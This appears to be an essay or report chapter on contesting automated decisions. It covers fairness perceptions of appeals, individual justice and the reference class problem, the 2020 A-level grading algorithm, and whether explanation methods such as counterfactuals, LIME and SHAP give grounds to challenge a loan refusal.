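The human had a different role in each experiment. In Kim's scenario, a bank employee supervised the software and stepped in only when its confidence was low, so a person might never have looked at Kim's case. In the rental experiment, a civil servant took advice from the software and decided every case. Yurrita and colleagues think this difference partly explains why they found an effect in the second experiment. But they had also changed the setting from a bank to a city government, and they asked many questions about the decision-maker before asking about fairness, which may have made participants think more about the civil servant.

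The American experiment is a better test because it varied the official's role and kept the rest of the story the same. Compared with full automation, perceived fairness was 0.20 points higher when an official sometimes made a separate analysis and 0.56 points higher when one always did. So occasional involvement may help a little. The study that used Kim's story could easily have missed an effect that small, because its researchers chose a sample size to detect differences of about half a standard deviation, and 0.20 points is only about an eighth of a standard deviation. Their finding is good evidence against a large benefit from occasional supervision, but weak evidence against a small one.

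How fair a procedure seems also depends on whether people see the alternatives side by side. People who read about several procedures can see what each one lacks, but someone who reads about only one has to judge it against whatever they imagine is normal. In an earlier experiment by Lyons and colleagues, participants who compared several kinds of appeal thought the one that accepted new information was the fairest. Yurrita and colleagues showed each person only one arrangement and found no such advantage. Both results can be right, because a direct comparison shows which appeal people would prefer if they knew the options, while most applicants will only ever see the one their lender offers.

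The stakes were also low, since nobody in these experiments lost a loan or a home. The researchers made Kim a third person to avoid bias, because people tend to call a decision fair when it favours them. This makes the effect of the procedure easier to see, but people may be more forgiving than they would be if they had been refused themselves. The temperature task did have a consequence for the person giving the rating, but it was only a little more or less monitoring.

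People may even prefer AI to a human decision-maker when they are the ones who lose out. *For Me or Against Me?* reports six experiments on decisions in organisations, in which people thought AI was fairer than a human when the decision went against them. They saw the AI as unemotional, and its advantage shrank when the researchers drew attention to AI bias. In contrast, Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, found that 4,250 people in Germany rated human decisions as fairer, including one that refused a mother a daycare place, but these people were judging someone else's refusal. People who have just been turned down might see AI as fairer because they prefer to think that nobody disliked them, though the two sets of experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure. In 2026, *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?* still described the research on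 human and AI decision-makers as mixed.

### Satisfaction without correction

An appeal can make a decision seem fairer before it has corrected anything. Participants in the loan experiment never learned the outcome of Kim's appeal or whether the bank had made a mistake, so they were rating the promise of an appeal. A bank that rejected every appeal could have made Kim the same promise and received the same ratings, at least until applicants found out.

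In Henning and Langenbach's experiment, even a justification that gave the applicant nothing to check made decisions seem fairer. Some participants read a letter that gave only the decision, while others read one that also said the authority had followed the "applicable regulations". The added phrase raised fairness ratings by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale when a human had decided and 0.3 when the decision was automated. Reasons specific to the applicant usually raised ratings much more, although the phrase worked just as well for a university application decided by a human.

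Human involvement can create the same unearned confidence. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did not tell participants how often any procedure was right, yet participants expected the one with the most human involvement to be the most accurate. In an experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova found that putting a human in the loop made people more willing to take up automated recommendations but made the resulting decisions less accurate, a loss that an organisation would miss if it looked only at acceptance.

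Satisfaction with a review is poor evidence that the review catches errors, though that doesn't make satisfaction worthless. Yurrita and colleagues argue that designers should aim for appropriate perceptions of fairness, meaning that people think well of a system when it is fair. To check whether perceptions are appropriate, a researcher has to know which decisions were wrong.

The overturn rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the review changes, is not enough to judge how well a review works. Suppose that 20 of 100 refusals are mistaken. A careful reviewer might reverse 15 of those and mistakenly reverse 2 of the 80 correct ones. A reviewer who picked 17 refusals at random would have the same overturn rate of 17%, but on average would correct only about 3 mistakes and make about 14 new ones. Researchers therefore need to count corrected mistakes and new mistakes separately.

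Researchers could do this with a paid online task in which software wrongly rejects some people's work and correctly rejects others'. They would randomly give participants no appeal, a sympathetic listener with no power, or a reviewer who can restore the payment. They would ask how fair the process was after the hearing and again after the result, and record who tried to complain elsewhere. If the powerless listener raised ratings as much as the real reviewer did, high ratings would not show that a process corrects mistakes. If the groups' ratings differed only after people knew the result, surveys taken straight after a hearing would be misleading. At the end, the researchers could pay everyone whose work was wrongly rejected.

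## What would it take to do justice to an individual case?

People often complain that an automated decision failed to capture the complexity of their case. They may mean that the decision-maker used false information about them, that its reasons don't apply to them, or that it ignored something relevant because the software had no place for it.

The loan applicant can complain of false information, because her file lists a settled debt as open. A calculation can also produce false information from true records. Lord Sales (2023), a UK Supreme Court judge, explains in *Information Law and Automated Governance* that Australia's "robo-debt" system averaged people's income data to work out whether the government had overpaid their benefits. Someone who worked for six months and then claimed benefits while unemployed would seem to have been earning all year. The system wrongly issued many debts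 this way.

A reason can fail to apply to someone even when the information behind it is correct. Suppose the lender tells the applicant that people with short employment histories often default, and that hers is short. Both statements may be true. But suppose short histories predict default mainly because people who keep losing jobs tend to have them. If hers is short because she has just finished a degree, the lender's reason does not apply to her.

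The remaining complaint is about her new job contract, which the model has no feature for. Sales describes a tax case with a similar problem, *HMRC v Tooth*. A taxpayer entered a loss in the blank space on a tax return instead of the box meant for it. The tax authority argued that the return was inaccurate because a computer would read it first and look at each box separately. The Supreme Court rejected this argument, holding that a document in English means the same thing even if a computer reads it.

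### What the job contract is worth

At a score of 0.58, about 580 of every 1,000 applicants with her recorded features repay and 420 default. Suppose that 174 of those who repay have a new job contract, as do 42 of those who default. Then 174 of the 216 people with a contract repay, so her chance of repaying given the contract is about 0.81, well above the lender's threshold of 0.60. Among the 784 people without a contract, 406 repay, or about 0.52.

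The lender would gain by counting the contract. It loses one and a half times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. If it approved all 216, the losses from the 42 defaults would cancel out the earnings from 63 of the 174 repaid loans, leaving the lender with the earnings from the other 111.

The original score was still accurate for the group it described, since 58% of all applicants with her recorded features do repay. But she belongs to many groups with different repayment rates, and the rates alone do not determine which group the lender should use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

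The most specific group available may be too small to give a reliable estimate of her chance of repaying. Suppose 20 of the 216 people with contracts are going to work in a shrinking industry, and only 9 of those 20 repay. If she is one of them, her estimated chance falls to 0.45 and the lender should refuse her again. But the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.66, a range that includes the threshold. Adding more details would eventually leave a group containing only her, and she has not yet repaid or defaulted. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach therefore recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but people can disagree about what counts as reliable.

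Courts have faced this problem too. Jorgensen's *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* recounts the American case of Charles Shonubi, who was convicted of smuggling heroin on eight trips. The sentencing court estimated the total by multiplying the amount found on him by eight. Shonubi appealed, and the appeal court sent the case back. Prosecutors then used average seizures from other smugglers arrested at the same airport. The appeal court sent the case back again because those figures were about drug trafficking in general, not about Shonubi.

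### Broken legs

Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) contains a famous example of a fact that a formula leaves out. An equation gives a professor a 0.90 probability of going to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would discard the prediction, even if broken legs were too rare to appear in the data behind the equation.

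The job contract resembles the broken leg, though it is less conclusive. A contract matters because it is three times as common among people who repay (30%) as among those who default (10%). But having one isn't always enough to justify a loan. If the same ratio held for an applicant who scored 0.30, a contract would raise her chance of repaying to only about 0.56.

Meehl also warned that people see broken legs too often. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, reported that when clinicians were free to depart from a statistical prediction, they made more wrong exceptions than right ones. A loan reviewer could easily make the same mistake. Suppose 30% of applicants sound sincere on the telephone, whether or not they will repay. Of the original 1,000 applicants, 174 who repay and 126 who default would sound sincere, so their repayment rate would still be 0.58.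 A reviewer who approved them all would lose the lender money while believing she had noticed something the statistical prediction missed.

Evidence that overrides a prediction can also be a formal ground for challenging a decision, but someone first has to judge how strong it is. The lender may have no figures on how often people with new job contracts repay. A reviewer would then have to estimate this from general knowledge, considering factors such as how secure the job is and how its salary compares with the loan payments.

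### Judging a case on its own merits

Counting the job contract may do the applicant justice, or it may just move her into a better group. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) uses the term "individual justice" for the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve this kind of justice.

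Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, points out that once developers have chosen the features and trained the model, everyone with the same features gets the same result. The model scores a loan applicant by what happened to earlier borrowers who resembled her. More features would make the comparison finer, but the score would still be based on other people's outcomes. A human reviewer may be able to look at information the model lacks and reason about mitigating circumstances in ways the model cannot.

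Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency, which requires treating like cases alike. Despite its name, the computer science measure called "individual fairness" is much closer to consistency. It requires a model to give similar results to people who are similar in the respects that matter for the task. A lender could satisfy it by refusing everyone who scores 0.58, without considering anyone's circumstances. Individual justice also differs from fairness between groups. A lender could equalise its error rates for men and women and still ignore the contract.

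In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that even decisions that seem highly individual rest on generalisations. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, uses Schauer's point about eyewitnesses. Even testimony that seems to be about Jones alone, such as "I saw Jones hit the guard", is useful only because people can generally recognise and remember faces.

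Chiao also compares two bail decisions. In one, a judge defers to an algorithm that weighs the arrested person's age, sex and alleged crime. In the other, the judge considers those facts along with demeanour, criminal record, unemployment and drug use. Both decisions rely on generalisations about how people with those characteristics behave, even though the second seems more individual. The main difference Chiao finds is that the algorithm's generalisations have been tested against data, while the judge's come from experience and professional opinion.

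I think Schauer is right about this, and it undermines the strongest version of Binns's claim.

A reviewer who approves the loan because of the job contract is still generalising about people with new jobs. A narrower requirement is easier to defend, namely that the decision-maker can consider a relevant fact that nobody anticipated when building the model. A person can do this, and software that reads free text can do it to some extent, since an applicant could send it the contract without the lender first creating a feature for it. Such software might still weigh the contract badly, and there are other arguments for having a human decide.

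Individual justice also conflicts with consistency less than it may seem. If the contract is a good reason to approve this applicant, it is a good reason to approve the other 215 people who have one, unless something else sets them apart. The conflict is sharper when only some of them get a hearing. Binns warns that applying human judgement unevenly can create inequities. An applicant who knows how to appeal might get a careful review of her circumstances, while someone with an identical contract who doesn't appeal is left with the score.

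The trade-off is older than machine learning. Heller's *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice* reproduces an account of the American sentencing guidelines, which were meant to reduce arbitrary differences between judges. Many judges objected that the guidelines kept them from properly considering the particulars of a case. A human judge still decided each case, but the rules limited what the judge could consider.

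### Treating someone as an individual

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2011), in *We Are All Different*, suggests that treating people as individuals means using all the relevant information that is reasonably available, whether statistical or not. On this view, the lender does nothing wrong by calculating 0.58, but it does if it refuses to look at the contract when the applicant hands it over.

Much depends on what counts as "reasonably available". A lender could hardly investigate the career prospects of everyone who applies, but it could also make evidence unavailable by giving people nowhere to send it. An appeal avoids both problems with little effort, because the applicant already has the contract and a strong motive to produce it.

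Benjamin Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, emphasizes autonomy more. He thinks we should give reasonable weight to evidence of how a person has shaped her own life, and should not judge her likely choices in a way that disparages her ability to make them. Paying off a debt and finding a job are examples of such evidence. Eidelson's account explains better than Lippert-Rasmussen's why ignoring them might be insulting as well as inaccurate. It offers less guidance on relevant facts that nobody chose, such as an illness that caused a missed payment.

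The stakes are higher in criminal law. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, imagines a concert where 99% of the audience got in without buying a ticket. If a court convicted someone on that statistic alone, it would make no difference whether she had bought a ticket. She would be punished for what other people did, and would have less reason to pay next time.

Jorgensen argues that the right to be treated as an individual protects people from having to bear unfair burdens because of other people's wrongdoing. The right allows statistical prediction only if people can know which variables the authorities use and avoid them by their own choices, and only if the authorities do not treat unchosen characteristics or signs of social injustice as evidence of lawbreaking. She thinks these conditions rule out the most common uses of algorithms in bail decisions and in policing street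 crime, but might allow algorithms to be used against white-collar crime.

These conditions do not fully apply to lending. Refusing a loan is not a punishment, and a lender has to predict what an applicant will do, whereas a criminal court usually has to establish what a defendant did. Still, an applicant has a better complaint about a refusal based on her postcode than about one based on payments she chose not to make.

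Insisting on individual evidence can also hurt the person making a complaint. Chiao discusses *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), in which a man sentenced to death in Georgia presented statistics suggesting that people who killed white victims were far more likely to receive that sentence than those who killed black victims. The US Supreme Court held that, even if the statistics were sound, he had not shown that any official discriminated against him personally. A loan applicant who suspects the lender's model is biased could face the same obstacle, because her own file would not show the pattern.

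### Would more data be enough?

The lender could add job contracts to its model. That would deal with this applicant's complaint and help others like her, so it is a good response when the same omission recurs. Endicott and Yeung describe a more ambitious hope, that data-driven personalisation could free law from its clumsy dependence on general rules.

Binns (2018), in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, contrasts two models of prediction from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. One is an imaginary demon that knows everything about the world and the laws of nature. The other is a modest formula for estimating a probability from past cases. If something happened in *s* of *n* cases, the chance that it happens next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Binns observes that people often present prediction systems as approximations of the demon, although these systems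 neither explain outcomes nor identify their causes.

The formula shows why more detail does not steadily bring a lender closer to the demon. For the 216 people with contracts, it gives 175/218, or about 0.80. For a group so specific that it contains no past borrowers, it gives 1/2, which only means that there is no evidence either way. Real models do better by using data from similar groups, but that is generalising again.

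More data can also make people worse off. Suppose the threshold were 0.55, so that all 1,000 applicants got loans. If the lender began asking about job contracts, the scores of the 784 people without one would fall to 0.52 and they would lose their loans, including 406 who would have repaid. Jorgensen cites Lippert-Rasmussen for the point that personalised treatment can be worse treatment. The lender would also have to collect more information about everyone, and each new field could contain an error. An appeal that lets people volunteer evidence avoids some of these problems, though it favours those who know what to send.

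### Being reduced to a percentage

Most people who object to automated decisions have not read this philosophy, but they raise many of the same points. In *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues interviewed 19 people in a British city about fictional decisions on loans, promotions, car insurance, overbooked flights and frozen bank accounts. The title comes from a participant who complained that a decision ignored a man's actual ability. The same participant pointed out that a borrower who failed to repay might suddenly have become terminally ill. Other participants were comfortable with statistics, or thought fairness was the wrong thing to ask of a computer.

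The researchers also compared four ways of explaining a decision. In one scenario, an insurer denied a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate. The explanation could take any of these forms:

- Input influence: how strongly each factor, such as her age or night driving, counted for or against her.
- Sensitivity: what would have changed the result, such as doing 10% or less of her driving at night.
- Case-based: a similar past customer, Claire, who had an accident the following year.
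- Demographic: how many people in various groups got the cheapest rate, such as 26% of those who regularly drove at night.

When 65 people saw all four styles of explanation for the same decision, they tended to rate the case-based one worst, especially compared with the sensitivity one. They may have resented the idea of being judged by what someone else did, which the mention of Claire's accident makes obvious. But the sensitivity explanation could come from the same model, based on data about the same past customers. It may have seemed fairer because it drew attention to something Sarah could change.

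In a separate experiment, 325 people each saw only one style of explanation, or none, and the differences largely disappeared. As with the different kinds of appeal, the choice of style may matter little to people who see only one. Believing the outcome was deserved correlated moderately with understanding the decision (0.36) and much more strongly with believing the process was fair (0.69). The decisions were hypothetical, and participants had no chance to appeal.

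Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) studied the same complaint in the workplace in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair*. In four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a large experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation, they found that people thought personnel decisions by algorithms were less fair than identical decisions by humans, because they assumed that the algorithms left out qualitative information and context. The researchers called this reductionism, and it could make a procedure seem unfair even if it removed human bias.

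Longoni and Bonezzi (2019), in *Resistance to medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that people were reluctant to use automated medical care partly because they thought it would neglect their unique characteristics and circumstances. People who saw themselves as more unique were more resistant. The effect disappeared when the researchers described the care as personalised, when it was for someone else, or when AI only supported a human's decision.

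The feeling vanished when participants considered other people's care, which is a problem for anyone who treats it as a reliable sign of injustice. Participants seem to have worried that a machine would miss what was special about them, but not what was special about others. The feeling also has limited force, since critics who reanalysed the data found that people preferred the automated provider when they knew it performed better. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied that they had never claimed that people always reject medical AI, only that resistance is one consideration among others, such as cost and performance.

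People may also give human decision-makers too much credit. In *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge found in experiments with 2,699 participants that people resist medical AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand human doctors' decisions. A patient may assume that a doctor has weighed everything unusual about her when the doctor has followed a rule of thumb.

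### The 2020 A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that most English students take at 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel the exams in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject from strongest to weakest.

Ofqual worried that teachers would be too generous, and that some would be more generous than others. It therefore set the parameters for an algorithm that, as Sales explains, used data including each school's past performance and the teachers' rankings of their students. For a large class, the algorithm started from the school's results in that subject over the previous three years and adjusted them if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the resulting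 grades in rank order, without using the teachers' estimated grades.

Suppose 10% of a school's past students had earned an A or better in history, and this year's class of 20 had earlier results similar to theirs. The top two students would get at least an A and the third would not, however good her essays were. If nobody at the school had recently earned the highest grade, A*, even an outstanding student would probably not get it.

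This method was unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual relied on teachers' estimates for groups of about five or fewer and gave them some weight in groups of up to about fifteen. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, and their share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points from the previous year, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools.

When students received their results on 13 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. That alone doesn't show that the algorithm was wrong, because the estimates were much higher overall than the previous year's grades. But a student whose teacher had judged her correctly could lose a grade, just like one whose teacher had been too generous. Apart from students' places in the ranking, the algorithm used nothing from their recent work that could distinguish the two cases.

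She might have found no false information to correct. Her school's past results were real, but other students had earned them. Her essays and mock exam results were evidence about her, but in a large class they could affect her grade only through the ranking. Schools could appeal if the algorithm had used the wrong data or if their past results were a poor guide to the current year. Students could not appeal directly because they thought their own work deserved a better grade. The government promised to let mock results support an appeal, but Ofqual withdrew its rules for this within hours of publishing them.

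After several days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm on 17 August. Each student got the teacher's estimate, or the algorithm's grade if that was higher. The share of entries graded A or above rose to about 38%, from about 25% in 2019. Students now had grades based on the judgement of someone who knew their work, but nothing corrected for differences between teachers any longer. A student with a strict teacher could get a lower grade than an equally good student with a generous one, and she still had no exam paper to have re-marked.

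## What must an explanation contain to give grounds for a challenge?

The loan applicant doesn't know that the lender's file lists her settled debt as open, that the model has no feature for her job contract, or that she missed the threshold by 0.02. She could learn some of this from an explanation. But most methods computer scientists have developed for explaining a model describe how its score depends on the file, without checking whether the file is correct.

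### Four ways to explain a score

Suppose her file records an income of €2,300 a month and two open debts, one of which she has settled. The lender could explain her score of 0.58 in several ways.

Software produces a counterfactual explanation by trying altered versions of her file until it finds one that is close to the original and would have led to approval. It might report that the lender would have approved her if her income had been €200 a month higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell made this method popular in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). The method is easy to use because the lender only has to run the model on altered files and doesn't need to understand how the model works inside.

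LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) approximates the model with a simple formula that works only for files like hers. The software makes many slightly altered copies of her file, records the score for each, and fits a linear regression to the results. The resulting formula might add 0.01 to the score for each extra €100 of monthly income and subtract 0.06 for each open debt.

SHAP divides the gap between her score and the average score among the features. If the average is 0.70 and her score is 0.58, the gap is 0.12. Suppose that only her debts and her short employment history set her apart from the average applicant. Taking her debts into account lowers the score from 0.70 to 0.60, and adding her employment history lowers it to 0.58. In the opposite order, her employment history lowers it to 0.66 and her debts then lower it to 0.58. So her debts lower the score by either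 0.10 or 0.08, and SHAP assigns them the mean of the two, 0.09. Her employment history gets the remaining 0.03. The 0.09 compares her with the average applicant, so she can't use it to work out how much her score would rise if the lender deleted one debt.

Anchors looks for a rule that almost guarantees the decision. For example, the lender might refuse 97% of similar applications with an income below €2,500 and at least two open debts.

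### Why "€200 more a month" is not an objection

The counterfactual about income is useful for recourse. She could look for extra hours or wait for a pay rise, then apply again. Even then she might not succeed, because counterfactuals usually treat features as independent. If she changed jobs to earn the €200, her employment history would be shorter and her score might fall.

The statement doesn't help her show that the refusal was wrong, because it is no more likely to be true of someone the lender misjudged than of someone it judged correctly. Nearly every refused applicant would have been approved with a high enough income, including those who would have defaulted. She could argue that a person earning €200 more is hardly any different from her. But someone earning €200 less than she does could say the same about her, and a lender that accepted every such argument would have no threshold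 left.

Some counterfactuals give more reason to suspect a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on a public dataset of 1,000 German credit applicants and found one whom it would reject for a loan of 1,344 but accept for a loan of 1,382. LIME also indicated that asking for more money improved this person's chances. As a sensible rule of thumb, asking for a larger loan should not make approval more likely. But the conflict with this rule doesn't show whether the model was wrong to reject the smaller loan or to accept the larger one. The researchers had deliberately used an overfitted model, one that had learned accidental patterns in its training data. It was right in about 68% of test cases, whereas approving everyone would have been right in about 70%.

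### Three meanings of a correct decision

Freiesleben and colleagues define what a challenge has to prove by distinguishing three decisions about the same person. They write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal.

- The normatively correct decision depends on the fact the lender cares about. If y(i) is 1 when person i would repay and 0 when she would not, then d⋆(i) = y(i).
- The epistemically correct decision depends on what her true features justify. Let p(x) be the real probability that someone with features x repays, and let τ be the lender's threshold. Then d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.
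- The actual decision depends on the lender's model p̂ and the features in its file, x̃, either of which may be wrong. Then d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

The loan applicant's lender approves people who score 0.60 or higher, so its rule uses ≥ instead of >. She scored 0.58, so its actual decision was 0 (reject). If she would have repaid, the normatively correct decision was 1 (approve). The epistemically correct decision depends on how often people with her true record repay.

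These definitions lead to four levels of contestability. The higher levels in this table give stronger grounds for reversing a decision.

| Level | What is wrong | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The lender refused someone who would have repaid | Evidence the model ignored |
| Epistemic contestability | Her true features justified approval | A corrected record; equally good models with different results |
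| Somewhere contestability | The lender makes the wrong decision about some file similar to hers | Counterfactuals or Anchors, combined with a correct rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | Some file similar to hers gets the wrong score, though perhaps the right decision | LIME, combined with a correct rule of thumb |

A decision can be contestable at the normative level without being contestable at the epistemic level. If 0.58 is the true probability for people with her features, refusing them all is epistemically correct, but 58 of every 100 refusals are still normatively wrong. None of those 58 people could show that their refusal was wrong by finding a fault in the model or their file.

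### Errors somewhere nearby

The standard methods reach only the lower two levels, even when the person's rule of thumb is correct. Freiesleben and colleagues show this with an artificial model. Each person has one feature, x, which is their true chance of repaying, and the threshold is 0.5. The model's score is 2x for people below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for everyone else, so the lender approves people only if x is between 0.25 and 0.75.

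The lender refuses an applicant with a 20% chance of repaying, and a counterfactual search finds that it would approve someone with a 26% chance. If people this similar should get the same decision, one of these decisions is wrong. The mistake is the approval, because a 26% chance of repaying is too low. The applicant who complained has found a real error, but correcting it would only take away someone else's loan.

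LIME can reveal an error that doesn't affect the decision. For someone at 0.60, LIME correctly shows that the model's score falls as x rises, when the score should rise. The model gives this person 0.80 instead of 0.60, but both scores are above the threshold, so the lender is right to approve.

The argument about Anchors is less convincing. Under the rule of thumb here, certain facts are enough to settle the decision, and the anchor shows that the model doesn't follow the rule. In the artificial example, the rule is that the lender should refuse everyone below 0.5, but the person who gets the explanation is at 0.55, so the rule doesn't cover them. If a correct rule of this kind required the lender to approve people like the loan applicant, refusing her would be wrong whatever the anchor showed. The hard part would be proving that the rule has no exceptions, which an anchor can't do.

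Most models make some errors, so finding one in a case similar to an applicant's is weak evidence that the lender was wrong to refuse her. It may still be a good reason for the lender to review the decision.

### Evidence that should change the decision

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think should lead a lender to reverse a refusal by its own standards.

The simplest ground for a challenge is an incorrect record. When the lender corrects its record of the settled debt, the applicant's score rises from 0.58 to 0.64 and passes the threshold. The argument assumes that the model gives the right decision when it has the right information, but a lender that relies on the model can hardly deny this. Since not every correction changes the result, the researchers want people to see the data the lender used and to have what-if access, which lets them run the model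 on a limited number of alternative inputs. The creditor's letter proves that the debt is closed, and the what-if result shows that correcting the record changes the decision.

She could also show that equally good models give different decisions in her case. Some of the choices made in training a model, such as the random seed that starts the process, are arbitrary. Suppose the lender repeats its training process 100 times with different choices and gets 100 models that perform about equally well, of which 35 would approve her and 65 would refuse her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 35 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked at random from the 100 has at least a 35% chance of being wrong. The researchers call this disagreement between models predictive multiplicity and want lenders to report it.

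This measure is of limited use to the applicant because it doesn't show how many models would approve her. It takes the smaller of the two shares, so it is 10% whether 10 or 90 of the 100 models would approve her. She has a strong case if 90 would, because the lender happened to pick one of the few that refuse her, but if only 10 would, most of the evidence supports the refusal. Even approval by 35 of the 100 seems a better reason to review her application more closely than to give her the loan.

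She would also want to know how far apart the scores are. If they all fall between 0.57 and 0.63, she is a borderline case under every model. If they range from 0.30 to 0.85, the lender knows much less about her than a single score of 0.58 suggests. The researchers recommend drawing the models at random, without regard to the person's features, which would also make it harder for a lender to pick models that support its decision.

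The third kind is overruling evidence, which is information the model did not use that would change the decision. The job contract is an example, because it raises her probability of repaying from 0.58 to 0.81 on the figures used earlier. The lender may have read its file correctly and still be wrong to ignore the contract, just as someone predicting whether a person will go to the cinema would be wrong to ignore that person's broken leg. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence, which says that beliefs should rest on all the available evidence.

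They also offer a proof that an ideal model makes no more normatively incorrect decisions, on average, when it uses more evidence. If this means the number of mistakes, it is guaranteed only when the threshold is 0.5. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 0.62 chance of repaying. A lender with a threshold of 0.60 approves them all, and 380 default. New evidence then divides them into 500 people with a 0.69 chance and 500 with a 0.55 chance, so the lender refuses the second group. It now makes 430 mistakes instead of 380, because it approves 155 people who default and refuses 275 who would have repaid.

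The lender is still better off, because a default costs it more than a wrongful refusal. If a wrongful refusal costs 1 unit and a default costs 1.5, the lender's losses fall from 570 to 507.5. So the principle gives the lender a good reason to consider the job contract, but it doesn't guarantee that fewer people will have grounds for complaint.

Overruling evidence is also the hardest kind to use, because the applicant has to explain why it makes her much more likely to repay, and she and the lender may end up negotiating. Sometimes the applicant has no evidence to offer. Someone who looks certain to default might later win the lottery and repay everything, but nobody could have shown this when the lender refused her.

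### Standards the lender would not accept

All of these arguments hold the lender to its own standards, so they don't help an applicant who disputes the rule itself. By the definitions above, a refusal based on her postcode can be epistemically correct as long as postcodes predict default, even if they do so because of past discrimination. Freiesleben and colleagues leave such ethical objections to the literature on fairness.

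The researchers also assume that both sides want the same thing. A lender that wants to lend to everyone who will repay should welcome proof that it has misjudged someone. A real lender may not welcome it, and they leave open who would then supply the evidence and who would mediate.

*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) suggests that lenders may prefer not to know how an AI reaches its predictions. In an experiment, participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of default risk. They were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation when explanations revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions and avoided the explanations. This avoidance faded when the explanations were framed as purely financial or the borrowers' demographics were hidden.

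### Enough to start a review

An applicant can ask a lender to reconsider its decision without first proving that the decision should be reversed. Huang and Grote distinguish an overturn standard, which requires evidence strong enough to reverse a decision, from a triggering standard, which requires evidence of a serious possibility of error. Under their account of contestability, people need only enough information to meet the triggering standard. This lower standard makes sense because the lender has the file and the model, and can investigate much more easily than the applicant can.

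It also gives counterfactuals a larger role. If she learned that the lender would have approved her if she were a man, with everything else the same, she would have a good reason to ask for a review. She wouldn't need to estimate her true chance of repaying, because the counterfactual identifies a feature that the lender should not have counted. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had this kind of use in mind when they suggested that counterfactuals could help people contest decisions as well as adapt to them.

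Getting the right counterfactual is difficult because several can be true of the same decision. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant that it would have approved her with €200 more income, or with one fewer open debt, but only the statement about debt would lead her to the error in her file. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same events. They add that recourse and contestation usually need different counterfactuals. People who want recourse need to hear about things they can change, such as income, while a challenge may depend on features the lender should not count, which are often things people can't easily change, such as race or age.

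A lender that wants to avoid challenges could choose whichever true statement is least useful to the applicant. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call this explanation hacking, and suggest that decision-makers give the explanation that best helps people understand why the decision was made. Huang and Grote reply that this is not enough, because a woman refused mainly for her low income should still be able to object if the lender would have approved an otherwise identical man.

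Providing every relevant counterfactual could take a lot of computation. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a job applicant would not have got an interview if she had been white, or if she had been a man, but would have got one if she had been a white man. Checking each feature separately would miss this. Two features give three combinations of changes to test, but ten give 1,023, even if each has only one alternative value.

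An applicant can find some errors without a counterfactual. If the problem is a false entry, such as a debt she does not owe, the lender can show her the file and ask whether it is correct. This is more reliable than relying on a counterfactual, which may not mention the debt.

In other cases, a counterfactual is useful only to someone who knows something the decision-maker doesn't. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, a vegan, whom a hospital's model rates at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have rated him differently if he weren't vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, and iron deficiency can cause fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the usual reason for the prediction doesn't apply to him. If the model is right about 95% of people, he now has grounds to think he is among the other 5%.

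This is overruling evidence too, and he can use the explanation to work out which of the many facts about his life to mention. Explanation methods therefore seem useful even when they don't provide evidence of a mistake themselves, because they can help someone find evidence.

People may not recognise this benefit. In a second experiment by Chan, summarised by Harvard University's D3 institute, participants assessed a loan that an AI had labelled "high risk", possibly because the borrower had a two-year employment gap. They first said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap had caused the label. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent the gap studying full-time for a professional certificate. This is a good reason to discount the label if the gap caused it, but a much weaker one if something else did. Participants undervalued the explanation because they did not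 anticipate how useful it would be when combined with the information about the certificate.

### Letting applicants test the model

Since nobody can choose one counterfactual that suits every applicant, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own on the model. The loan applicant might first ask what would happen if the settled debt were removed. If that made no difference, she could ask about a different postcode or age. This would prevent the lender from deciding which possibilities she hears about.

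She still might not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with a headache who knows her own habits better than the doctor does, but doesn't know which ones could be causing it. They suggest giving people model cards (short documents about how a model performs), along with the features that matter most on average. They also want case workers who know the system to help people use their queries well. This support would make the proposal more useful but also more expensive.

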